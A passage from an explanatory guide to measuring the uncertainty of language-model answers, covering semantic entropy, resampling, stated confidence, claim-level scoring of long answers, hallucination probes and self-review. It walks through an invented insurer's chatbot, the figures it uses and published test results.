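If the entailment model assigns every pair a probability of 0 or 1, the example has 7² + 2² + 1² = 54 matching pairs out of 100, so U = 0.46. This score can count answers that overlap in meaning as partial matches, whereas grouping treats any two answers as either the same or different.

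Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

For the ten answers, H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). When a vendor returns log-probabilities, the software can weight the groups by the model's own probabilities. The black-box version uses observed shares instead, as *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) explains. To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, *HalluScan* (2026) divides it by ln K, the largest possible entropy, which here gives 0.80/2.30 = 0.35.

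| Ten answers grouped as | Majority share | Pairwise uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Entropy divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

The scores can rank questions differently by uncertainty. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than the 7, 2, 1 split, although its leading answer has less support. Entropy also describes all the answers to a question together, so to decide whether to release "60 days", the insurer needs that answer's own share, which is 0.20.

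### How rough a small sample is

Suppose the model would answer "30 days" 70% of the time if the insurer asked it thousands of times. The share in a sample of K answers has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / K)

That is about 0.20 for five draws, 0.14 for ten and 0.10 for twenty. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Small samples also tend to make the model look more certain than it is. If the model answers "30 days" 70% of the time, all five draws will give that answer in 17% of cases (0.7⁵), and all ten will in 3%. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from 59% of samples of five and 35% of samples of ten. *Mind the Unseen Mass* uses 100 draws as its reference for how many different meanings a model would produce.

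The Good–Turing estimate, one of the formulas that correct for unseen answers, multiplies the number of groups by K/(K − m), where m is the number of groups with only one answer. The example has three groups, one with a single answer, so the estimate is 3 × 10/9 ≈ 3.3 groups.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested such corrections in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which compared 13 methods on seven sets of questions and four models. On GPT-5.4, the corrections changed the AUROC of semantic entropy by at most 0.025 on any set. Most of the entropy scores were poor before correction, and a correction can't do much when every answer is in one group.

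Pawar and colleagues also varied the number of draws from three to twenty. Ten gave the highest average AUROC, though the best number differed between question sets. A buyer could reasonably start with ten in their own test. Five may be enough to find weak topics, because random errors partly average out over many questions, but it is a rough basis for a decision about one customer's answer.

### When the temperature is fixed

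Customers can't change the temperature of some models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Resampling still works if the fixed setting leaves some randomness. Many published tests used a temperature of 1.0 anyway.

Ding also tried resampling without controlling the temperature, sending 48 graduate-level science questions ten times each to three earlier Claude models. The rank correlation between agreement among the ten answers and correctness was 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.44 for Opus 4.7 and 0.29 for Haiku 4.5. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but agreement was clearly informative about correctness for at least one model.

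Losing control of the temperature may not matter much, because a higher temperature does not reliably help. Pawar and colleagues tested a classifier that combined agreement with token probabilities. When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that require several facts but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions.

The insurer can check a model whose temperature is fixed by sending it 50 questions ten times each. If hardly any questions produce more than one group of answers, the insurer needs another source of variation.

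### Rewording the question

The obvious source of variation is the question's wording. "What excess applies to a burst pipe?" can be rephrased as "How much would I have to pay myself if a pipe burst?" Rephrasing the question changes the model's token probabilities even when everything else stays the same. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the resulting variation input uncertainty.

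A method called SPUQ compares the answer to the original question with the answers to the reworded ones and takes a weighted average of the similarities. A rewording that differs more from the original question gets a lower weight, but this only partly protects against bad rewordings. If a rewording changes "burst pipe" to "leaking pipe", a different clause may apply and the correct answer may change. The insurer's staff should read the rewordings before relying on them.

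For multiple-choice questions, the tester can change the order of the options. Ding did this with 48 questions, sampling 50 answers for each order. The most common answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Some of the agreement under a fixed order therefore came from an option's position in the list.

### How the methods compare

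Wang and Zhang ran the most complete comparison of black-box methods. They tested 24 methods on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two open Qwen3 models, using 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw false answers).

Methods that needed repeated answers used five per question, generated at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-5.1 graded the answers to the three open-ended datasets against reference answers, and software graded the multiple-choice answers. The table gives averages over the four models and the three open-ended datasets.

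| Type of method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence from one answer (4 methods) | 0.70–0.77 | 0.14–0.25 |
| The same four, averaged over five answers | 0.79–0.83 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Resampling without stated confidence (11 methods) | 0.76–0.78 | 0.12–0.21 |
| BSDetector | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 |

For all four ways of asking for stated confidence, asking five times was clearly better than asking once. Hedging words improved the most, from 0.70 to 0.79. They were still the weakest form of stated confidence in this test, although they had done best on the exam questions used by Tao and colleagues.

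The best way to ask was to have the model list several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. With one response, this method had an AUROC of 0.77, about the same as resampling without stated confidence had with five. With five responses, this method's AUROC rose to 0.83 and its average ECE was 0.09, the lowest of all.

The eleven resampling methods had similar scores, with semantic entropy at 0.76 and the pairwise entailment score at 0.78. Methods based on entailment did slightly better on average than those based on embeddings, and Wang and Zhang suggest that embeddings miss conflicts over names, dates and quantities. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on other questions, including mathematics and programming. The pairwise entailment score and a similar score, also computed from entailment between pairs, did best overall.

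SPUQ, which used the original question and four rewordings, had an average AUROC of 0.78, no better than repeating the original question. But on GPT-5-mini, the only closed commercial model tested, it averaged 0.77 over the three datasets, while the methods that repeated the original wording scored between 0.72 and 0.75. Rewording may therefore be more useful with commercial models, though results from one model are weak evidence.

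Many resampling methods produce scores that are not probabilities, so Wang and Zhang used another 50 questions to convert them. The ECE figures for these methods therefore depend partly on the conversion, which stated confidence numbers don't require.

#### When repetition made calibration worse

On CoQA, GPT-5-mini gave the right answer about 95% of the time. When it reasoned and then stated its confidence once, its ECE was 0.01, which is almost perfect. Averaging over five answers raised the ECE to 0.11 and the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.09. DeepSeek-V3.2's ECE on the same dataset rose from 0.06 to 0.11.

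Wang and Zhang attribute the low scores to a few odd answers, which pull the average down when the model is nearly always right. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.95 for each of five answers, but one answer is grouped separately from the other four. If the software counts that answer as no support, the score is 4 × 0.95 / 5 = 0.76 for an answer that is right about 95% of the time. Repetition had made the scores too low, whereas most stated confidence is too high. A buyer whose assistant is already very accurate should check for this before paying for extra answers.

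On GPT-5-mini, asking repeatedly did not improve the ranking for the best prompt, the candidate list. Its average AUROC was 0.82 with one answer and 0.81 with five. The CoQA figures in these averages are rough, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes only about 25 errors in 500 questions.

#### Multiple-choice questions

The results were different on TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.69, while a method using a single list of candidate answers reached about 0.80. The best method, at 0.86, had the model write an argument for each option before giving probabilities. If a question has a short list of possible answers, making the model consider all of them seems to help more than repeating the question. The insurer could use this approach for the burst-pipe excess.

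### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Averaging stated confidence over repeated answers, grouped by meaning, already combines two signals, the confidence numbers and the way the answers group. BSDetector, SteerConf and DiNCo combine signals more explicitly.

DiNCo gives half the weight to agreement between answers and half to stated confidence, after comparing that confidence with the confidence in rival answers. In simplified form,

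C = ½ × A + ½ × c / max(1, c + r)

where A is agreement, c is the stated confidence in the chosen answer and r is the sum of the stated confidences in its rivals. (The full formula gives less weight to rivals that duplicate each other or don't contradict the answer.)

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers "£250" ten times out of ten with a stated confidence of 0.9, but also assigns a confidence of 0.6 to the rival answer "£400". Agreement is 1 and the second term is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so the combined score is 0.80. Agreement alone showed no uncertainty, and the stated 0.9 showed very little. The combined score is lower because it takes into account the confidence the assistant assigned to a contradictory answer.

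SteerConf prompts the model several times for an answer and a confidence score, with some prompts pushing it to be cautious and others to be confident. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a measure of how consistent that confidence is and by the share of responses that give the most common answer. SteerConf had the best average AUROC on the open-ended questions, but it was very poorly calibrated on GPT-5-mini's CoQA answers, with an ECE of 0.44. Wang and Zhang think the model reacted too strongly to the prompt that asked for the least confidence.

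BSDetector did no better than plain resampling. It gives 70% of the weight to agreement between answers and 30% to the model's rating of its own answer as correct, incorrect or not sure. That rating has only three possible values, so it probably separates good answers from bad ones less finely than a comparison with rival answers would.

These combinations help to identify doubtful answers but may not improve the answers themselves. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight model settings and five benchmarks. Weighting did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 cases. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

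Althoubi also fitted a score to six signals, including agreement, token probabilities and answer length. On the four benchmarks he had not used for fitting, the score ranked answers no better than agreement alone. Stated confidence was not among the six signals, so this result does not contradict those for DiNCo and SteerConf. But it is a good reason to test any combination of signals on new questions.

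### What each answer costs

Wang and Zhang rate the cost of each method only as low, medium or high, so a buyer has to calculate the actual amount. Suppose one request uses 2,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 500 output tokens, including any reasoning, at $10 per million. (These prices are also invented.) One answer then costs $0.009.

| Draws per question | Cost per question | Cost of 20,000 questions a month |
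|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.009 | $180 |
| 5 | $0.045 | $900 |
| 10 | $0.090 | $1,800 |

The vendor charges for the documents again with each sampled answer, unless it discounts repeated input. Grouping the answers costs much less than sampling them if the entailment model is small. The service can send the requests at the same time, but must then wait for the slowest reply.

Stopping early saves money. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the answers reached a consensus, and it used an average of 19.8 draws per question instead of 50, with no increase in the error rate of the majority answer. The insurer could draw three answers and add seven more only if the three disagree. If 80% of questions stop at three, the average is 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4 draws. However, stopping at three can miss inconsistency, because an answer that the model gives 70% of the time will still appear in all of the first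 three draws in 34% of cases.

Given Wang and Zhang's results, I expect most buyers would do well to start with a single request for a list of candidate answers.

Such a request costs about a fifth as much as five draws and ranked answers about as well as resampling did without stated confidence. The insurer could then reserve resampling for a monthly audit of a few hundred questions, or for answers where a mistake would be expensive.

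### Errors that the model repeats

Every score based on agreement relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the majority share is 1 and the entropy is 0, the same values as for a right answer repeated every time. No score based on agreement alone can distinguish the two cases.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect on four open models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random draws all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the only errors in the test were ones that varied. When the only errors were self-consistent, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than chance and often worse. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary, which makes them look more doubtful than the repeated errors.

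Estimates of how common such errors are differ widely:

- *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test.
- Pawar and colleagues found that all the sampled answers fell into one group for between 39% and 99% of hallucinations, depending on the dataset.
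- In Ding's main test, gpt-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. At least 80% of the draws agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Since 52% of all its majority answers were wrong, about seven in ten of its errors had this level of agreement.

Part of the spread comes from the definitions, since requiring identical text is stricter than requiring the same meaning. The 99% comes from summaries of invented financial texts with similar names and figures, and it is probably too high. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by their embeddings, which can put two summaries in the same group even if they give different amounts. On GPT-5.4's summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, but a score that kept the finer differences between the same answers reached 0.75, so the answers had evidently varied in ways that the grouping hid.

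Ding's figure depends on very hard questions and a 2025 model that got about half of them right. Still, 53 students ran the tests with prompts they wrote themselves. For 28% of the questions put to gpt-4.1, every student who tried the question got a wrong answer with high agreement, so rewording would not have exposed those errors.

Reasoning seems to make errors more repetitive. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, drawing eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a hard multiple-choice exam, the chance of a match rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

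But the models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and agreement remained a good signal. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94 with reasoning on and between 0.87 and 0.96 with it off. The questions were mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams, where software can compare answers exactly. Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on questions closer to office work and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62.

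A buyer can work out how much repeated errors limit its own scores. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the model repeats in every draw, and s the share of right answers that it repeats in every draw. Repeated errors tie with the right answers that never vary and rank above those that do. Even if the score ranks every other error perfectly, the AUROC cannot exceed

(1 − r) + r × s / 2

The insurer sends each question behind its 200 marked answers ten times, which costs $18 at the prices above. Of the 55 wrong answers, 22 never change, so r = 0.40. Of the 145 right answers, 130 never change, so s = 0.90. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 / 2 = 0.78, and more draws would not raise this limit. If r were 0.12, the limit would be 0.93.

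The 22 repeated errors are worth reading one by one because they often have a cause the insurer can fix. The assistant may be copying £250 from the old booklet, misreading an exclusion the same way each time, or accepting a false assumption in the customer's question. Resampling can't reveal any of these problems if the answer stays the same.

Token probabilities can help a little where the vendor returns them. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, Pawar and colleagues found that an uncertainty score based on these probabilities was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored as more certain than the median correct answer. To catch the rest, the insurer needs something other than the model's repeated answers, such as the current policy wording,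 a second model or a member of staff.

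## Scoring sentences and claims in long answers

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain an error. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". The sentence makes several claims (single checkable statements) about her nationality, profession and date of birth. A model may be sure that she was an American aviator but unsure of the day she was born. One score for the sentence can't show this difference, and one score for a whole biography is even less informative because it covers more claims.

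The insurer has the same problem when a customer with a burst pipe asks what the policy pays for and the assistant replies in five sentences. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) If the reply has a single score of 0.77, a member of staff has to check all five sentences. Scoring each sentence separately would let them start with the lowest-scoring one.

Comparing whole answers, which works for short ones, also works badly for long ones. Each long answer includes details the others leave out, so each may end up in its own group. Semantic entropy will then be high even if the answers never contradict each other.

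*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares black-box methods that avoid this problem. Each method splits the answer into sentences or claims, scores each piece, and combines the scores if the buyer wants an overall score.

### Splitting the answer

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences, but splitting it into claims takes one extra request to a language model. In an example from the prompt that Bouchard and colleagues used, one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes eight claims. Three of them overlap: he was the command module pilot, he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. An error about his role would therefore count three times.

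The biographies in their tests averaged about five sentences and 23 claims. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand. One misreported the original answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Three other claims were missing from the lists. Policy wording may be harder to split because much of it is conditional. For example, "The policy covers burst pipes unless the house has been empty for 30 days" must not be shortened to "The policy covers burst pipes".

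The error rate also depends on whether claims or sentences are scored. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, 28% of the claims were wrong, but 54% of the sentences were, because one wrong claim makes a whole sentence wrong. A vendor could report either figure for the same text.

### Scoring each piece

The simplest method compares each sentence or claim with several resampled answers. Let s be the sentence or claim, y₁ to y_m the resampled answers, and p(y_j, s) the probability, according to an entailment model, that answer y_j entails s. The score is the average:

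c(s) = (1/m) × [p(y₁, s) + … + p(y_m, s)]

Suppose the assistant writes "You must report the damage within 30 days", and the insurer draws five more answers to the same question. The entailment model returns 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The sentence's score is the average, 3.5/5 = 0.70.

The 0.1 could mean that the third answer gives a deadline of 60 days, or that it doesn't mention a deadline. Average entailment treats the two cases alike. An alternative is to average one minus the probability of contradiction, which counts an omission as support. Bouchard and colleagues found that average entailment ranked claims better for every model and dataset they tried. Omissions seem to be informative, perhaps because a detail that appears in only one answer out of ten is more likely to be invented. But average entailment also gives a low score to a true but minor detail if the other answers leave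 it out.

**Matching sentences.** Entailment models can struggle to compare one sentence with a long text. Software can instead split each resampled answer into sentences, find the one that best supports s, and average the scores of these best matches. With ten resampled answers, an answer of five sentences needs about 250 comparisons and one of 25 claims needs 6,250, which was too many for Bouchard and colleagues to run.

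**Asking questions.** A model turns the claim into a question and answers it several times, and software measures how well the answers agree. "You must report the damage within 30 days" becomes "How many days do you have to report the damage?", which has one right answer. Many claims are harder to convert. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can produce a different true answer each time, and the disagreement lowers the score of a true claim. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of right answers, and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer.

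The full sentence about Ryan lists all five professions, and "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. This helps explain why the question method usually worked better on sentences than on claims. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) propose a newer version that combines questions with agreement across resampled answers. They report that it did better than earlier methods on two sets of long answers.

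Graph-based methods collect every distinct claim from all the resampled answers and link each claim to the answers that entail it. Counting a claim's links gives the same result as average entailment with yes-or-no judgements. Other measures also use the rest of the graph. Closeness centrality, for example, is high when a claim is a few links away from everything else, so a claim scores higher if the answers that contain it also contain widely shared claims.

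### How well the scores find errors

Bouchard and colleagues tested these methods on five models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 short biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model answered every question once and then ten more times for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each claim and sentence against the relevant Wikipedia article.

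The table shows the range across the five models on the biographies, using the best version of each method. The number of extra requests is for an answer with five sentences and 25 claims.

| Method | AUROC | Extra requests to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim compared with whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 31 |
| Stated confidence in each claim | 0.59–0.69 | 26 |
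| Claim turned into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 176 |
| Sentence compared with whole answers | 0.65–0.72 | 10 |
| Sentence matched with sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 10 |
| Sentence turned into questions | 0.65–0.69 | 65 |

The science and geography questions were harder. The best method for each model had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.72 on claims and between 0.57 and 0.67 on sentences. Across both datasets, the best results ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 on claims and never exceeded 0.716 on sentences.

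Comparing claims with whole answers was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph method needs about three times as many requests for almost no gain, so buyers have little reason to choose it.

Five resampled answers are enough. Going from one to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. With five, the claim method takes six extra requests, or about five cents at the invented price of $0.009 each from the previous section. With ten resampled answers, the comparisons took about 20 seconds per answer on a single low-end graphics card. That is fast enough for a monthly audit but slow for a live chat, unless the insurer buys faster hardware.

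The scores were less useful as probabilities. Average entailment on claims had an ECE between 0.10 and 0.17, and some graph measures were far worse. PageRank ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its ECE was 0.71. PageRank scores for a whole graph add up to 1, so in a graph with dozens of claims, each one scores close to 0 whether it is true or not.

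#### How far to trust these results

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers as well as the other models'. When GPT-4o regraded samples from four of the models, it agreed with Gemini's grades on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences, and agreement was no higher or lower for Gemini's own text. The grading therefore looks sound for claims, though somewhat less so for sentences.

Bouchard and colleagues all worked at the health company CVS Health during the study, and they also maintain uqlm, the open-source toolkit that contains every method they tested. They gain little if one method in the toolkit beats another, but a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence. They chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles for the science and geography questions, and models may make different errors on obscure topics.

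The age of the models is a bigger concern. As models improve, a growing share of their errors recur in every draw, and scores based on agreement between draws miss those errors. Buyers of a late-2026 model should therefore measure the AUROC on that model, since it may be lower than for older models.

### Combining the scores

Suppose the five sentences of the reply to the customer with the burst pipe have these scores:

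| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The policy covers water damage from a burst pipe. | 0.96 |
| The policy also covers the cost of finding the leak. | 0.94 |
| You pay the first £400 of the claim. | 0.90 |
| You must report the damage within 30 days. | 0.70 |
| The policy pays for a hotel for up to 60 nights. | 0.35 |

The first reply has an average score of 0.77 and a lowest score of 0.35. A second reply with five sentences that all score 0.75 has a lower average but a much higher lowest score. An insurer that checks replies with low averages would look at the second reply before the first, although the first contains the more doubtful promise.

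In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the average score of an answer's claims was a better guide to its accuracy than the lowest score. On the biographies, the average entailment score had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of claims that were right, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for a score based on semantic entropy. The average entailment score did much worse on the other questions, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.50. Using the lowest score instead of the average reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17.

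But that test favours the average, because it grades an answer by its average accuracy. The insurer counts an answer as wrong if any claim in it is wrong. The lowest score is the more natural choice under that rule, and wherever one false statement can cause serious harm. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge this for high-risk uses.

The lowest score tends to fall as answers get longer. Suppose each true claim has a 5% chance of scoring below 0.5, independently of the others. An answer with five true claims then has a 23% chance of including at least one score that low, and an answer with 25 has a 72% chance. A fixed cut-off would flag most long answers, so the insurer should test the lowest score separately on short and long ones.

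### Removing or weakening doubtful claims

A service can delete doubtful claims rather than only flag them, then have a model rewrite what remains. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

More than half of the claims the filter deleted were true. Of every 100 original claims, 72 were right. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were right, so it removed about 23 of the 28 errors and about 27 true claims.

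Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much filtering removes from the answers of a more recent commercial model, GPT-6 Luna. Their system searches Wikipedia first, then scores each claim by how closely it resembles the retrieved passages instead of by resampling. They set the cut-off so that at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no unsupported claim. On 60 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the filter kept 36% of claims on average and removed every claim from 49% of the answers.

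The share of non-empty answers with every claim supported rose from 65% to 85%. This is below the 90% target, but Rehman and Yeh count an empty answer as fully supported, which brings the overall figure to about 92%. A buyer who sees such a target should ask how many answers were empty. Filtering removed fewer claims on trivia questions, where 70% were kept at the same target. Stricter targets can remove most claims. In the earlier *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two older models kept between 4% and 31% of their claims at a target of 95%.

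Deleting a true claim can also mislead. If the filter removes "Cover stops when the house has been empty for 30 days" and keeps "The policy covers burst pipes", the accuracy of the remaining claims may go up while the customer learns less about an important exclusion. The rewritten text also looks more certain than the original, because nothing shows that doubtful claims were removed. Bouchard and colleagues mention this risk, and their toolkit keeps the original answer and all the scores.

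Goren and colleagues make doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them outright. The model gives a confidence score for each claim, then writes a series of less specific versions of the doubtful ones and scores those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes the cut-off, and deletes the claim if none does. For example, Amelia Earhart's full date of birth might become "July 1897" or "1897".

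To measure what this preserves, they count how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. If N is the total and n is the number who fit the claim, the information in the claim is

I = 1 − ln n / ln N

which gives 0.39 for "born in London" and 0.28 for "born in England". The vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deletion keeps none.

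On biographies by GPT-5.2, making claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered the average error rate across different levels of retained information by 36%. The average improvement over five models was 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. For the insurer, "An excess applies, and your policy schedule gives the amount" is less helpful than a correct "£400", but much better than a wrong figure or no mention of an excess.

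### Flagging passages as the model writes them

Resampling can flag a sentence only after the model has generated the other answers. A faster approach uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations as the model writes each token. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. On long answers by the open model Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts.

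Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the labels for training and testing, using web search. When Obeso and colleagues tested this labelling process by planting 904 errors in otherwise accurate text, it caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracks errors through a model's reasoning step by step. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a warning score that crosses its threshold about one token after an error begins. At the token level, 72% of its flags were right, and it caught 68% of the invented details. A service that stopped the model at every flag would prevent some bad answers, but more than a quarter of the flagged tokens would be false alarms.

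Customers of closed commercial models can't use these probes directly, because they don't see the models' internal numbers. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model can detect invented details in another model's text, so a customer could run a commercial model's answer through an open model that has a probe. This might help with details about famous people or court cases, but probably not with an insurance excess listed in a private booklet that the open model has never seen.

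Other detectors need only the text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mark the wrong tokens in finished solutions, mostly in mathematics. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. On four sets of mathematics problems, their smallest detector scored between 61 and 65 out of 100, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, scored between 51 and 56. But the small detector also flagged 5% to 11% of the tokens in correct solutions. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes a detector that checks each token against the source documents and merges the doubtful ones into highlighted passages.

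A buyer can ask an ordinary commercial model to score its sentences as it answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after every sentence. The service can then hold back a low-scoring sentence before the customer sees it. The scores add only a few tokens per sentence, but they have the usual weaknesses of stated confidence. When Bouchard and colleagues asked models to rate individual sentences in biographies the models had written, the AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.67.

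### What commercial products show

Some commercial assistants already display a reliability label, but it may cover the whole answer, so readers can't use it to identify which sentence to check. Unique's *AI Answer Assessment* describes a green, yellow or red label that appears below a finished message and indicates a low, medium or high level of hallucination.

Inventive AI also gives each response one confidence score, which it describes as the system's assessment of the response's reliability. The score starts at "High", and the system lowers it for several kinds of problem. The signals include the percentage of sentences that contain references and how well the text matches the source material. These checks are reasonable, but they produce a rule-based rating, not a measured probability that the response is correct, so a reply could cite the 2025 booklet in every sentence and still give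 the wrong excess.

A buyer who wants each sentence marked separately may therefore have to build that feature, for example with uqlm, which returns a score for every claim. Do and Ostrand (2025) tested three ways to display such scores: colouring the whole answer by score, colouring only the parts below a threshold, and printing the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, the second method would colour only the sentence about the hotel in the insurer's reply. The insurer would also need to explain what the colour means, because Augenstein (2026) found in *When Should I Trust This?* that people interpret signs of AI confidence in very different ways.

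## Verification checks before an answer is released

When a vendor describes its answers as "verified internally", it may mean that the same model reread its draft or that software tested the draft against written rules. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass any check based on agreement between its answers, and it may well approve that answer on rereading. To catch those errors, a check usually needs something the model did not have when it wrote the answer.

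| Check | What happens | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The model rereads its draft and keeps or revises it | A second attempt, but no new facts |
| Chain-of-verification | The model writes questions about its draft, answers them and revises | New facts only if it can search |
| Second model | Another model judges the draft or answers the question itself | Different training |
| Groundedness detector | A classifier compares the draft with the retrieved documents | A test of whether the documents support the draft |
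| Rule-based check | Software tests the draft against formal rules | Rules that staff have approved |

### What one check does to 1,000 answers

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) A check flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
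| Released | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 released answers, 30 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.6%. Of the 160 flagged answers, 70 (44%) are wrong, so staff who review them will find nothing wrong with more than half.

The check is right about 880 of the 1,000 answers, so its vendor could advertise 88% accuracy, but a check that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on the same answers. A buyer should instead judge the check by the share of wrong answers it catches (70% here) and the share of right answers it flags (10%).

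If the assistant improved so that only 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a check with the same two rates would catch 14 of them and flag 98 right answers, so only one flag in eight would be justified. In practice the catch rate might also fall, because the errors a better assistant still makes are often harder to spot.

### The model reviews its own answer

In the simplest form of self-review, the service sends the question and the draft back to the model and asks for a revised answer. A longer version asks the model to critique the draft and then revise it. Researchers call self-review "intrinsic self-correction" if the model gets no search results, test results or human comments.

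In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models this way. Some questions were logic puzzles in which the model had to find a set of true-or-false values that satisfied a list of conditions, and others came from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The percentages below are shares of all questions.

| Model and test | Right before | Fixed | Broken | Right after |
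|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own answers to the multiple-choice questions, it corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones but changed more than a third of the right ones to wrong answers. On the logic puzzles, it corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all the right ones. A solution to such a puzzle is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the conditions one by one. Self-review also tended to help more on BBEH tasks whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65).

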